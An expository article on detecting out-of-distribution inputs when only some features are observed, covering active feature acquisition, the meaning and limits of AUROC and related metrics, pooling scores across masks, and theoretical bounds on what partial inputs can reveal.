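# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from a partial set of features, and the cost in accuracy

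## What does it mean to flag an out-of-distribution input from some of its features?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. For example, a doctor might use a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to help diagnose a patient after ordering three of the dozens of tests the hospital could run. If the patient's disease appears nowhere in the training data, the classifier will return one of the diseases it was trained on, possibly with a high probability. A detector should flag the case before anyone acts on that diagnosis, using only the three test results.

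Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) described much the same problem in *Towards Robust Active Feature Acquisition*. They warned that a system that picks its own tests may order an arbitrary set for such a patient and then predict a known disease. The detectors they reviewed needed a complete set of measurements, so they were little help.

A feature is one measured value of an input, such as a blood test result or the brightness of a pixel. The values seen so far form the observed subset, written x_o, and the mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features have been observed. A patient with results for the first and third of five possible tests has the mask (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Software usually fills the gaps with zeros, so a model needs the mask to distinguish a measured zero from a missing result. *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (Li and Oliva, 2024) therefore appends the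 mask to the input. The budget is the number of features, or the total cost, allowed per input.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A detector uses x_o and its mask to compute an OOD score, which is higher for inputs more likely to be OOD. It flags inputs that score above a chosen threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD patients but also sends more ID patients for needless review. AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold.

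### A new class, or a known class under new conditions

A patient can fall outside the training distribution for two reasons. The disease may be new, which researchers call semantic shift, or the disease may be familiar but the measurements look different, perhaps because a new X-ray machine produces darker images. The second case is called covariate shift. It changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In practice, a change in measurements can also alter P(Y | X). For example, if a blood analyser drifts out of calibration, the same reading now means something else.

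Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag inputs with covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detection for image classifiers, treats these inputs as in-distribution, on the grounds that a classifier should handle them. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts any difference between the training and test joint distributions of inputs and labels as out-of-distribution. Flagging a dark X-ray from an ordinary pneumonia patient is therefore a false alarm under the first definition but a correct detection under the second.

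*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes the usual division of new classes into near-OOD classes, which resemble the training classes, and far-OOD classes, which do not. Near-OOD classes are generally harder to detect. According to *COOkeD*, far-OOD test sets also tend to have a large covariate shift, so a detector may do well on them by responding to the changed appearance rather than the new class. A partial set of features hides some of the difference from the training classes, so a patient with a very unfamiliar disease can still have normal results on three tests.

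### Missing by accident, or not bought

A feature may be missing because a sample was lost or a sensor failed, in which case it cannot be recovered, or because the system has not acquired it yet. Li and Oliva (2020) start from this distinction in *Active Feature Acquisition with Generative Surrogate Models*, noting that traditional methods either require all features in advance or treat missing ones as unobtainable.

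Statisticians classify missing values by what causes the gaps. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classification for this setting. Values are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the patient, missing at random if the gaps depend only on available values, and missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, as when the sickest patients are too ill to sit for a scan.

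Features that a system chose not to acquire fit the middle category. Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, call an acquisition rule deployable if it uses only the observed values and the mask, never the label or the values it has not acquired. A mask from such a rule cannot depend on anything hidden, which is convenient for a detector because the mask holds no extra information about the missing values. The mask still depends on the observed values. In an example from Li and Oliva, a low blood value leads a doctor to order a biopsy and a high one an MRI. A detector trained on randomly chosen subsets, as the PO-MSMA detector of Li and colleagues was, will therefore be used mainly on the subsets that the acquisition rule tends to select.

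### Buying features one at a time

Active feature acquisition (AFA) means choosing for each input, one at a time, which feature to observe next, usually at a cost. The aim is to make this quantity small:

L(ŷ(x_o), y) + α C(o)

Here y is the true label, ŷ(x_o) is the prediction from the observed features, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. C(o) is the total cost of the set of features o, and α is the weight given to that cost relative to the loss. With α = 0 the system can measure features without penalty, but with a large α it predicts from very few of them.

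*A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) calls α a soft budget because it lets the system acquire more features for hard cases, whereas a hard budget sets a limit for every input. For their OOD experiments, Li and colleagues fixed the number of features and removed the agent's option to stop early. Otherwise, when a detector missed an OOD input, they could not have told whether the agent had acquired too few features or the wrong ones.

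Searching directly for the best set o would require looking at every feature first, which defeats the purpose. AFA researchers therefore treat the task as a sequence of decisions, a Markov decision process. The state is the mask together with the observed values. An action either acquires one more feature or stops. Each acquisition gives a reward of minus α times the feature's cost, and stopping triggers the prediction and gives a reward of minus the loss. With α = 0.1, three tests of cost 1 each and a final loss of 0.2, the rewards add up to −0.5, which is the objective with its sign reversed. A fourth and last test is worth acquiring only if it is expected to cut the loss by more than 0.1. No term in this sum depends on whether the patient resembles the training data.

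The acquisition policy is the rule that picks the next feature. A greedy, or myopic, policy picks the feature with the largest immediate benefit, usually measured by expected information gain, H(y | x_o) − E[H(y | x_o, x_i)]. Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and x_i is the candidate feature. This policy fails when features are useful only in combination.

Rezvan and colleagues give an example with a budget of 2. The first feature indicates which of two others equals the label, and each of these three uses 1 unit of the budget. A fourth feature, the shortcut, uses 2 units and matches the label 75% of the time. The first feature alone predicts the label no better than chance, so a greedy policy chooses the shortcut and reaches 75% accuracy, while a policy that plans two steps ahead reaches 100%. Missing values in the training records can make the planning policy choose the shortcut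 too. If each of the two features that can equal the label is missing with probability p, and the learner ignores which values were missing, its estimate of the accuracy from starting with the first feature drops to 1 − p/2. When p exceeds one half, that estimate is below 75%, so the learner chooses the shortcut however many records it has.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the total reward of whole episodes, can in principle find the longer plans, but it is hard to do well here. The agent is penalized at every step but receives the reward for its prediction only at the end, so it has trouble working out which of the acquired features helped. The number of options is also enormous, since an image of 784 pixels has 2^784 possible masks.

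GSMRL, the method that Li and Oliva introduced in 2020, eases both difficulties with a generative model, one that learns how features and labels vary together. The model estimates the distribution of any unobserved features given any observed ones. It serves the agent in two ways:

- After each purchase it supplies an intermediate reward, the fall in entropy of the label (with a discount factor on the second term). If a test moves two equally likely diseases to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, and the agent earns about 0.53 when the discount factor is 1.
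- Before each purchase it supplies side information: the current prediction and its probability, imputed values for the unobserved features with their uncertainties, and the expected information gain of each candidate.

Li and Oliva prove that the intermediate rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. Aronsson and colleagues caution that such rewards can still lead an agent to choose features short-sightedly. The two claims are compatible because training may not reach the optimal policy.

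The problem is more basic for an OOD patient. In its standard form for classification, GSMRL computes the probability of each disease by Bayes' rule, which discards how poorly the results fit the known diseases overall. It multiplies the likelihood of the observed results under each disease by how common that disease is, then divides by the sum of these products over all known diseases. Suppose two known diseases are equally common, and the patient's results have a likelihood of one in a billion under the first and one in a hundred billion under the second. After the division, their probabilities are 99% and 1%. Entropy falls and the agent receives its reward for information gained, even though the results fit neither disease.

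### What acquisition methods are judged on

The field's own evaluation methods do little to expose this. In the standard setting that Aronsson and colleagues describe, a system learns from fully observed data and then works on new inputs "from the same distribution". They class GSMRL among the hybrid methods, which combine learning from episodes with a model of the features. Their open problems do not include OOD inputs, but do include stopping rules, delayed test results, and evaluation on medical records that contain only the tests someone ordered. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) has since taken up the last of these.

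*AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the first standard benchmark for AFA. Its 13 datasets include medical records, particle-physics data, images and several synthetic puzzles. It plots accuracy, or F1 (a measure better suited to unequal class sizes), against the number or cost of features acquired, and compares methods separately under soft and hard budgets. It scores every method with the same external classifier, and also with the method's own classifier if it has one, to avoid mistaking a better classifier for a better choice of features.

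Greedy methods did better than their reputation suggests. With soft budgets they were often among the best, whereas the reinforcement-learning agents mostly did worse than AACO, a planner that doesn't use reinforcement learning, and many varied widely from run to run. Greedy methods did worse on problems where planning helps a lot. For one synthetic puzzle, Schütz and colleagues prove that a greedy policy needs an average of 13(2n + 1)/16 features for perfect accuracy, where n is the number of blocks that may contain the informative features. With five blocks that is almost nine features, compared with 3.25 for the best policy. These results weaken the case that Li and colleagues made in 2021 for building on reinforcement learning, although the comparison did not include GSMRL.

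The benchmark does not test OOD inputs, because its training, validation and test inputs all come from the same dataset. The omission is a little surprising, since the collection includes both MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), which share an image format. Giving digits to a system trained on clothing would be an easy first test, and Li and colleagues had already used this pair of datasets.

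Work from late 2026 uses similar measures. Meng and colleagues report accuracy across a range of budgets, and on a medical dataset their method recovers 90% of the attainable gain in accuracy for under a quarter of the acquisition cost. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) also reports dollar costs and the share of cases in which a method stops on its own. One greedy method, DIME, stopped early in about 97% of cases after an average of 0.4 purchases, with an accuracy of 15%. The best method reached 45% at about $27 per case. Stopping as early as DIME did would also leave a detector with almost no purchased features to score.

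### Seeing the difference, and paying for it

Whether a detector can flag an OOD input depends on which features have been observed. Suppose a patient has a new disease that produces the same blood counts as influenza and differs only in the level of one liver enzyme. Until someone measures the enzyme, no detector can distinguish this patient from one with influenza. An agent that learned to tell known diseases apart may never order that test. Li and colleagues noted more generally that features that help predict the label may reveal little about whether an input is OOD, so they added a reward from the detector to the agent's training.

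To detect an unfamiliar disease, the hospital has to give something up. It can add the enzyme test to the others and pay for an extra measurement for every patient. It can lower the alarm threshold and turn away more people with ordinary influenza. Or it can keep the budget at three tests and replace one that helps distinguish influenza from pneumonia with the enzyme test, which would lead to more wrong diagnoses among patients with familiar diseases.

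## What does AUROC measure, and what does it leave out?

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, summarises a detector's decisions at every possible threshold in one number.

The ROC curve plots the detection rate, the share of OOD inputs caught, against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. Suppose a hospital tries a detector on six patients. The three ID patients have OOD scores of 1, 2 and 4, and the three OOD patients have scores of 3, 5 and 6. With the threshold at 4.5, the detector catches two of the OOD patients and raises no false alarms. At 3.5 it also flags the ID patient who scored 4, so the false-alarm rate rises to one third. At 2.5 it catches the last OOD patient, and any lower threshold only adds false alarms.

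The curve moves to the right only when the threshold passes an ID patient. Each of these steps is one third wide, and its height is the share of OOD patients who score above that ID patient: 2/3 for the one who scored 4, and 1 for the other two. The area is therefore 1/3 × (2/3 + 1 + 1) = 8/9, or about 0.89. Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are nine ways to pair an OOD patient with an ID patient, and the OOD patient scores higher in eight of them, the exception being 3 against 4. The two counts always agree, which is why the area equals the probability that defines AUROC, with half credit for ties. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) writes it as:

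AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a random OOD input and S⁻ the score of a random ID input.

### Why researchers use it

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses AUROC because the right threshold depends on how someone weighs misses against false alarms, and that weighting isn't specified in a general comparison of detectors. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reviews the later literature and finds no paper that left AUROC out. Li and Oliva also report it for PO-MSMA instead of fixing a threshold.

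AUROC also does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, because the detection rate is calculated only over OOD inputs and the false-alarm rate only over ID inputs. If the hospital tested a hundred times as many ID patients with the same distribution of scores, the area would still be 8/9. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare a detector that outputs probabilities with one that outputs distances.

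AUROC gives weight to thresholds nobody would use. Baranovski (2026) proves in *One Curve, Different Weights* that AUROC equals one half plus an average of the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This average gives equal weight to every fraction of inputs flagged, so flagging the top 10% counts as much as flagging the top 80%. Most of that average matters little to a hospital that can review only 2% of its patients.

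### A high AUROC with too many false alarms

Suppose the ID scores follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD scores follow N(2, 1). *A Covariate-Adjusted Homogeneity Test with Application to Facial Recognition Accuracy Assessment* (2023) gives the AUROC for normal scores as Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Here the AUROC is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92, which most readers would take as a sign of a good detector.

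To catch 95% of the OOD patients, the hospital has to lower the threshold to 0.355, and about 36% of ID patients score above that. Suppose one patient in a hundred is OOD. Among 10,000 patients, the detector catches 95 of the 100 OOD patients but also flags about 3,580 of the 9,900 ID patients, so fewer than 3% of its alarms are right. If half the patients were OOD, 72% of the alarms would be right, but AUROC would still be 0.92.

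The 36% is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, meaning the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. A detector that guesses at random has a false-alarm rate of 95%. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) instead fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% and reports the detection rate. In the example, the detector catches 64% of OOD patients at that threshold. If one patient in a hundred is OOD, about 11% of the patients it flags are actually OOD.

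Papers usually call the first of these measures FPR95, but the same name is also used for a different measure. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, treats ID as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in use, and some papers that did not state which one they followed. The two conventions give the same value in the example above because the ID and OOD score distributions have the same shape. If the OOD scores had mean 3 and standard deviation 2, AUROC would be 0.91, and FPR95 would be 61% under one convention and 25% under the other.

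### Are precision-recall measures better when OOD inputs are rare?

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, here called recall, and the AUPR is the area under that curve. For the six patients, precision is 1 when the detector catches the first OOD patient, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so the AUPR is the average of these values, 0.92. If each ID patient were replaced by a hundred with the same score, the last precision would fall to 3/103 and the AUPR to 0.68, but the AUROC would stay at 0.89.

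Because of this sensitivity, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR as their second measure, noting that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detection in graph data, likewise recommends AUPR when OOD inputs are rare, because AUROC can then be overly optimistic.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule behind this advice. They show that AUROC is 1 minus the average false-alarm rate when the threshold is set at each OOD input's score in turn. AUPR is also 1 minus an average over these thresholds, but each false-alarm rate is multiplied by the share of inputs that are ID and divided by the share of all inputs flagged at that threshold. High thresholds flag few inputs, so false alarms among the top scores lower AUPR the most. Correcting one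 wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring scores raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPR more near the top.

The choice of metric therefore depends on which mistakes matter, not only on how rare OOD patients are. If a hospital can review only its fifty highest scorers, it should care most about the top of the list. But a hospital worried about missing a new infection should care about the OOD patients with low scores, and AUPR gives them little weight however rare OOD patients are.

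McDermott and colleagues also found that optimising for AUPR favours subgroups in which positives are more common. They simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly made the change to the scores that most improved AUPR. Performance improved in the first group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation AUROC fell in the second. In active feature acquisition, if the policy sends most OOD patients down one route of tests, picking a detector by AUPR could likewise improve detection on that route and worsen it on the others.

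Precision still matters to the people who answer the alarms. They need to know it at the threshold they intend to use and with the proportion of OOD patients they expect. They cannot get that from the AUPR of a benchmark with a different proportion of OOD patients.

### One detector, several OOD datasets

An AUROC value depends on the OOD dataset used to compute it. Researchers typically compute a separate value for each dataset, and when they report error rates, they often set a separate threshold for each dataset too. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that a deployed detector has one threshold, chosen before anyone knows what the OOD inputs will look like.

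They tested two detectors on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ODIN had an AUROC of 99.1% against one set of unfamiliar photographs, Tiny ImageNet, and 89.9% against SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. With one threshold that gave 5% false alarms, it missed about 4% of the first set and 51% of the second. Setting the threshold on a separate OOD dataset, CIFAR-100, cut the misses on SVHN to 17% but raised false alarms to almost 20%. The other detector, SNGP, missed only 5% of SVHN at the 5% setting but did worse than ODIN on Tiny ImageNet, missing 14%. (How to choose a threshold for deployment is a separate problem.)

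Their other objection is that AUROC ignores how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. A detector that gives every ID input 0.49 and every OOD input 0.51 has a perfect AUROC, yet a slightly misplaced threshold would make it misclassify every input in one of the groups. They propose the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), which averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so lower is better. A detector that gives every ID input 0 and every OOD input 1 has an AUTC of 0. The detector with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 has an AUTC of 0.49, barely better than the 0.5 of a random detector.

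AUTC has had some use since, for instance in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding. But it is harder to interpret than it looks, because it depends on how the scores are scaled. Stretching the second detector's scores around 0.5 would bring its AUTC close to 0 without changing any decision, as long as the threshold was moved to match. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list this sensitivity among the measure's limits, and they leave open whether wider separation makes detection more robust in practice. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, kept AUROC as its main measure.

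Small differences in AUROC may also be due to chance, because test sets are finite. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) corrects the false-alarm rates used to compute AUROC so that they hold with 99% confidence. On standard benchmarks, the correction lowers AUROC by about 1 or 2 percent, which is as large as many of the gaps between competing detectors.

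Even a reliable AUROC does not show whether the flagged inputs are the ones the classifier gets wrong. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) ranks fourteen methods by OOD detection and by how well they identify avoidable prediction error, and the two rankings largely disagree. Some papers, such as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), use joint measures that also count the classifier's mistakes.

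### Scores from different masks

AUROC compares the score of every OOD input with the score of every ID input. With partial observation, some of these pairs are patients who had different tests, and comparing them makes sense only if scores from different masks are on the same scale. This problem doesn't arise in most of this literature.

OOD scores are often not comparable between patients with different numbers of test results. One common score is the negative logarithm of the probability density of the observed values. If ID patients' results are independent and each follows N(0, 1), each result adds about 1.4 to the score on average, so ID patients with ten results average about 14.2. A patient with three results, each two standard deviations from the mean, scores only 8.8, although such a pattern is rare among ID patients.

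Suppose that with mask A the ID scores follow N(0, 1) and the OOD scores N(2, 1), while with mask B they follow N(5, 1) and N(7, 1). AUROC is 0.92 within each mask. If the ID and OOD inputs are each split evenly between the masks, the pooled AUROC is the average of four comparisons, by a decomposition that *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives for groups of patients. Two compare inputs with the same mask and give 0.92 each. In the other two, OOD inputs with mask B almost always outscore ID inputs with mask A, but OOD inputs with mask A outscore ID inputs with mask B only 2% of the time. The average is about 0.71, so the pooled AUROC understates how well the detector separates ID from OOD inputs that have the same mask.

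Pooled AUROC can also overstate how well a detector works. If every OOD patient gets mask B and every ID patient gets mask A, the pooled AUROC is almost exactly 1. It would still be above 0.999 if the detector could not separate OOD from ID patients within either mask, with all scores following N(0, 1) under mask A and N(5, 1) under mask B, because the scores would differ by mask and the mask matches the group exactly.

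An acquisition policy can produce a milder version of this pattern by itself. Under the earlier rule, patients get an MRI after a high blood value and a biopsy after a low one. If most OOD patients in the test set have high values, the pooled AUROC partly reflects a real difference in the blood test. It does not show that the detector can pick out an OOD patient among the other people who had an MRI, and the advantage disappears for a new disease with ordinary blood values. Old hospital records are even more misleading because a doctor chose the tests after seeing the patient, so the mask may reflect the doctor's suspicion even when no measured value supports it.

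Medical statisticians know this problem from diagnostic tests whose results vary with a covariate such as age or sex. In *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018) construct cases in which the covariate shifts everyone's result without changing how well the test works. With their settings, the closed form above gives an AUROC of 0.72 at any fixed value of the covariate. Pooling everyone gives 0.70 if the covariate has the same distribution in sick and healthy people, 0.91 if sick people tend to have higher covariate values, and 0.38 if they tend to have lower ones.

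Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each value of the covariate, so that the false-alarm rate is the same everywhere, and then average over the sick group. When the covariate is the mask, this amounts to replacing each score with its percentile among ID inputs with the same mask. In the example with half of each group on each mask, the pooled AUROC after this conversion is 0.92, as it should be. But the conversion needs enough ID inputs for every mask. Choosing 3 tests out of 24 gives 2,024 possible masks, and with images almost every input may have its own mask. If the policy never gives ID patients mask B, the test records contain no ID scores from which to compute percentiles for it.

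When there are too many masks to treat one by one, a check from reinforcement learning could help. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander that develops a fault a third of the way through each faulty run. One detector had a high AUROC mainly because its score changed between early and late steps even in runs without a fault. When they compared faulty steps only with fault-free steps from the same moments, its average AUROC fell to 0.539, close to chance. They also recommend a null test, which labels the later part of a fault-free run as faulty and checks whether AUROC departs from 0.5. A researcher with complete records could run a similar test for masks using only ID inputs, applying the masks that OOD inputs received to half of them and the usual ID masks to the other half. If the scores separate the two halves, they depend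 on the mask.

The published results on partial inputs mostly pool masks. Dietterich and Zemicheal (2018), in *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values*, removed randomly chosen features from each test case and computed one AUROC per test set. Because the masks were random, they could not reveal which cases were anomalies, but pooling them may have made the detectors look somewhat worse than they were. Li and Oliva report AUROC for each budget, which rules out differences in the number of features but not in which features the agent chose. PO-MSMA takes the mask into account when it computes a score, which should make scores from different masks more comparable but does not guarantee that they are on the same scale. Because the agent chose the masks, any remaining mismatch could make the AUROC too high or too low.

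AUROC for each mask is still not enough if the system will use a single threshold. In the example both masks have an AUROC of 0.92, but a common threshold of 3.5 misses 93% of OOD patients with mask A and flags 93% of ID patients with mask B. A report on a detector for partial inputs should therefore state:

- the budget, and whether the system could stop early;
- which masks occurred, who or what chose them, and how often each group received each one;
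- the OOD dataset;
- AUROC by mask, or by groups of similar masks where there are too many;
- the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, with the convention spelled out, and the false-alarm rate by mask at any shared threshold.

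## How much can any detector learn from part of an input?

No detector can outperform one based on the exact ID and OOD distributions. If p(x) is the probability density of an input x among ID inputs and q(x) is its density among OOD inputs, the best OOD score is the likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x). For example, a patient whose results are three times as common among OOD patients as among ID patients scores 3.

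By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratios catches at least as many OOD inputs as any other rule with the same false-alarm rate. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) points out that this rule therefore also gives the highest possible AUROC. In the earlier example, where ID scores followed N(0, 1) and OOD scores N(2, 1), the ratio is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x. Ranking patients by x is thus optimal, and no further processing of that score can raise the AUROC above 0.92.

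### Removing features cannot help the best detector

A detector that uses only the observed subset x_o can also run on the complete input by ignoring the other features, so the best detector for complete inputs is at least as good as the best detector for any subset. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which no operation on the data, including deleting features, makes two distributions easier to tell apart.

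If every OOD result could also occur in an ID patient, the ratio for x_o equals the average of the full ratio over ID patients with the same observed values. For example, suppose everyone with the new disease that produces the same blood counts as influenza has a high level of the liver enzyme, as does one influenza patient in a hundred. With the enzyme measured, the ratio is 100 for a high level and 0 for a low one. Without that measurement, the ratio is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, so the blood counts are no evidence either way.

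### The total-variation ceiling

How much a subset can reveal depends on how far apart the two distributions of observed values are. The total variation distance D measures this. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

D = sup_B |P(B) − Q(B)|

Here P is the ID distribution of the observed values, Q is the OOD distribution, and B ranges over all sets of possible observations. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. When half the inputs are OOD, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − D)/2. For N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), D is about 0.68, so even the best rule misclassifies 16% of an equal mixture of the two.

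A ceiling on AUROC follows in a few steps. Suppose a detector flags the observations in a set B. Its detection rate is Q(B) and its false-alarm rate is P(B), so the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most D. At a false-alarm rate of f, the ROC curve can be no higher than f + D, and it can never go above 1. These two limits cut a triangle off the upper left corner of the plot, with two sides of length 1 − D. The area that remains is:

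AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − D)²/2 = 1/2 + D − D²/2

The upper bound is just under 0.60 when D = 0.1 and 0.875 when D = 0.5. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of ways to detect machine-written text, credits this bound to Sadasivan and colleagues. They used it to argue that even the best detector becomes less effective as machine text becomes more like human text.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the formula as the exact AUROC of the best detector, but it gives only a ceiling. For the two normal distributions the ceiling is 0.95, while the best AUROC is 0.92. The best detector reaches the ceiling only in special cases, such as when ID values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and OOD values evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. In general, its AUROC lies between 1/2 + D/2 and the ceiling. The lower bound holds because the best detector's ROC curve is concave and at some point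 is D above the diagonal.

### When a policy picks the features

The derivation also holds when the mask differs between inputs, and the ceiling has the same form. If an acquisition policy picks the features, the detector observes both the mask and the feature values, so D is the distance between the ID and OOD joint distributions of the mask and values.

A deployable policy never uses hidden values, so the record contains no information about the patient beyond what is in the complete input. The record's D is therefore at most the D of the complete input. This limit can fail when a doctor chose the tests after seeing the patient.

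A policy can still do better than any fixed subset of the same size. For example, an input could have three bits, with a budget of 2. The first bit is a fair coin flip that determines which of the other two is informative. The informative bit is 0 in ID inputs and 1 in OOD inputs, and the remaining bit is another fair coin flip. A policy that reads the first bit and then the informative one separates the groups perfectly, but every fixed pair of bits has D = 1/2 and a best AUROC of 0.875.

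### Features that are useless alone

Suppose an input consists of two bits. In ID inputs the bits are always equal, 00 or 11 with probability one half each. In OOD inputs they always differ, 01 or 10, again with probability one half each.

Either bit alone is a fair coin flip in both groups, so D is 0 and any detector that uses only one bit has an AUROC of 0.5, however much data it was trained on. With both bits, D is 1, and a detector that checks whether they match has an AUROC of 1.

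Suppose a new disease breaks the link between two blood values that normally rise and fall together. Each value would look ordinary on its own, and only the combination would be strange. A greedy policy may stop before measuring either value, because neither helps at the first step.

### More features can hurt a real detector

Real detectors are built without knowledge of the OOD distribution, so the data-processing inequality does not guarantee that they do at least as well with all the features as with only some of them. Suppose an ID input has 100 independent features, each following N(0, 1). In OOD inputs, one feature is shifted up by 3 and the other 99 are unchanged. The detector scores an input by its squared distance from the ID mean, which is the sum of its squared feature values. For any fixed set of features, this score ranks inputs in the same order as their negative log density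 under the ID distribution.

If the detector uses only the shifted feature, the score averages 1 for ID inputs and 10 for OOD inputs, and the AUROC is 0.97. With all 100 features, the average is 100 for ID inputs and 109 for OOD inputs. The shift still adds 9, but the 99 uninformative features raise the standard deviation of the ID scores to about 14, so the AUROC falls to 0.67. In some experiments, standard anomaly detectors also performed better after researchers removed attributes.

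Removing features at random does not solve the problem here. If the detector is given ten features that include the shifted one, its AUROC is 0.86. A random choice of ten omits the shifted feature 90% of the time, which leaves an AUROC of 0.5, so the average is about 0.54.

The other 99 features don't affect the likelihood-ratio detector. Its score on all 100 features is exp(3x − 4.5), where x is the shifted feature, and its AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.98. Squared distance does worse because it gives every feature equal weight, which is reasonable if the designer doesn't know where the shift will be. A designer who assumes only that one unknown feature will be unusually high could do better than squared distance by scoring each input by its largest value, which would give an AUROC of about 0.80 on all 100 features.

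Zhang and colleagues prove that for essentially any score, even one that uses the exact ID density, there are OOD distributions against which it does no better than random guessing. The proof works because a score reduces each input to a single number. An OOD distribution can therefore spread probability differently among inputs with the same score while keeping the distribution of scores the same.

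Their example has two independent features that each follow N(0, 1), and the detector scores inputs by log density. To make an OOD input, they draw an ID input and, if its two values have opposite signs, flip the sign of the second. The flip does not change the input's distance from the centre, so log density has the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs, and its AUROC is 0.5. A detector that checks whether the signs agree reaches an AUROC of 0.75. This is a continuous version of the two-bit example, because each feature alone still follows N(0, 1).

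### When can a detector be learned?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study what a learner can guarantee if it trains only on ID inputs. They consider a set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, and a class of decision rules the learner must choose from. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error of any rule in the class, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set.

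If the set contains every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions, detection is not learnable for any class with more than one way of dividing inputs into ID and OOD, because some of the distributions overlap. Let π be the share of test inputs that are OOD. The error of a fixed rule is (1 − π) times its error on ID inputs plus π times its error on OOD inputs, so it is linear in π. When the distributions overlap, the lowest achievable error is not linear, because the best rule changes with π. For example, if ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(2, 1), the best threshold is 1 when half the inputs are OOD and about 3.3 when one in a hundred is. ID training data contain no information about π, so no algorithm can match the best rule at every value of π.

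AUROC does not depend on π, which removes this obstacle. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to AUROC and still found detection unlearnable in general. A learner must choose one ranking of inputs, but different OOD distributions call for different rankings. In the 100-feature example, the best ranking for a shift in one feature uses that feature alone, so no single ranking is best for shifts in both the first and second features.

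Fang and colleagues prove that even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable for model classes with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns a class can fit. For fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping pairs of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

They also show that if the set contains finitely many ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, one rule can be nearly optimal both for ID inputs and for every OOD distribution that might accompany them. Their theory also covers image problems in which OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

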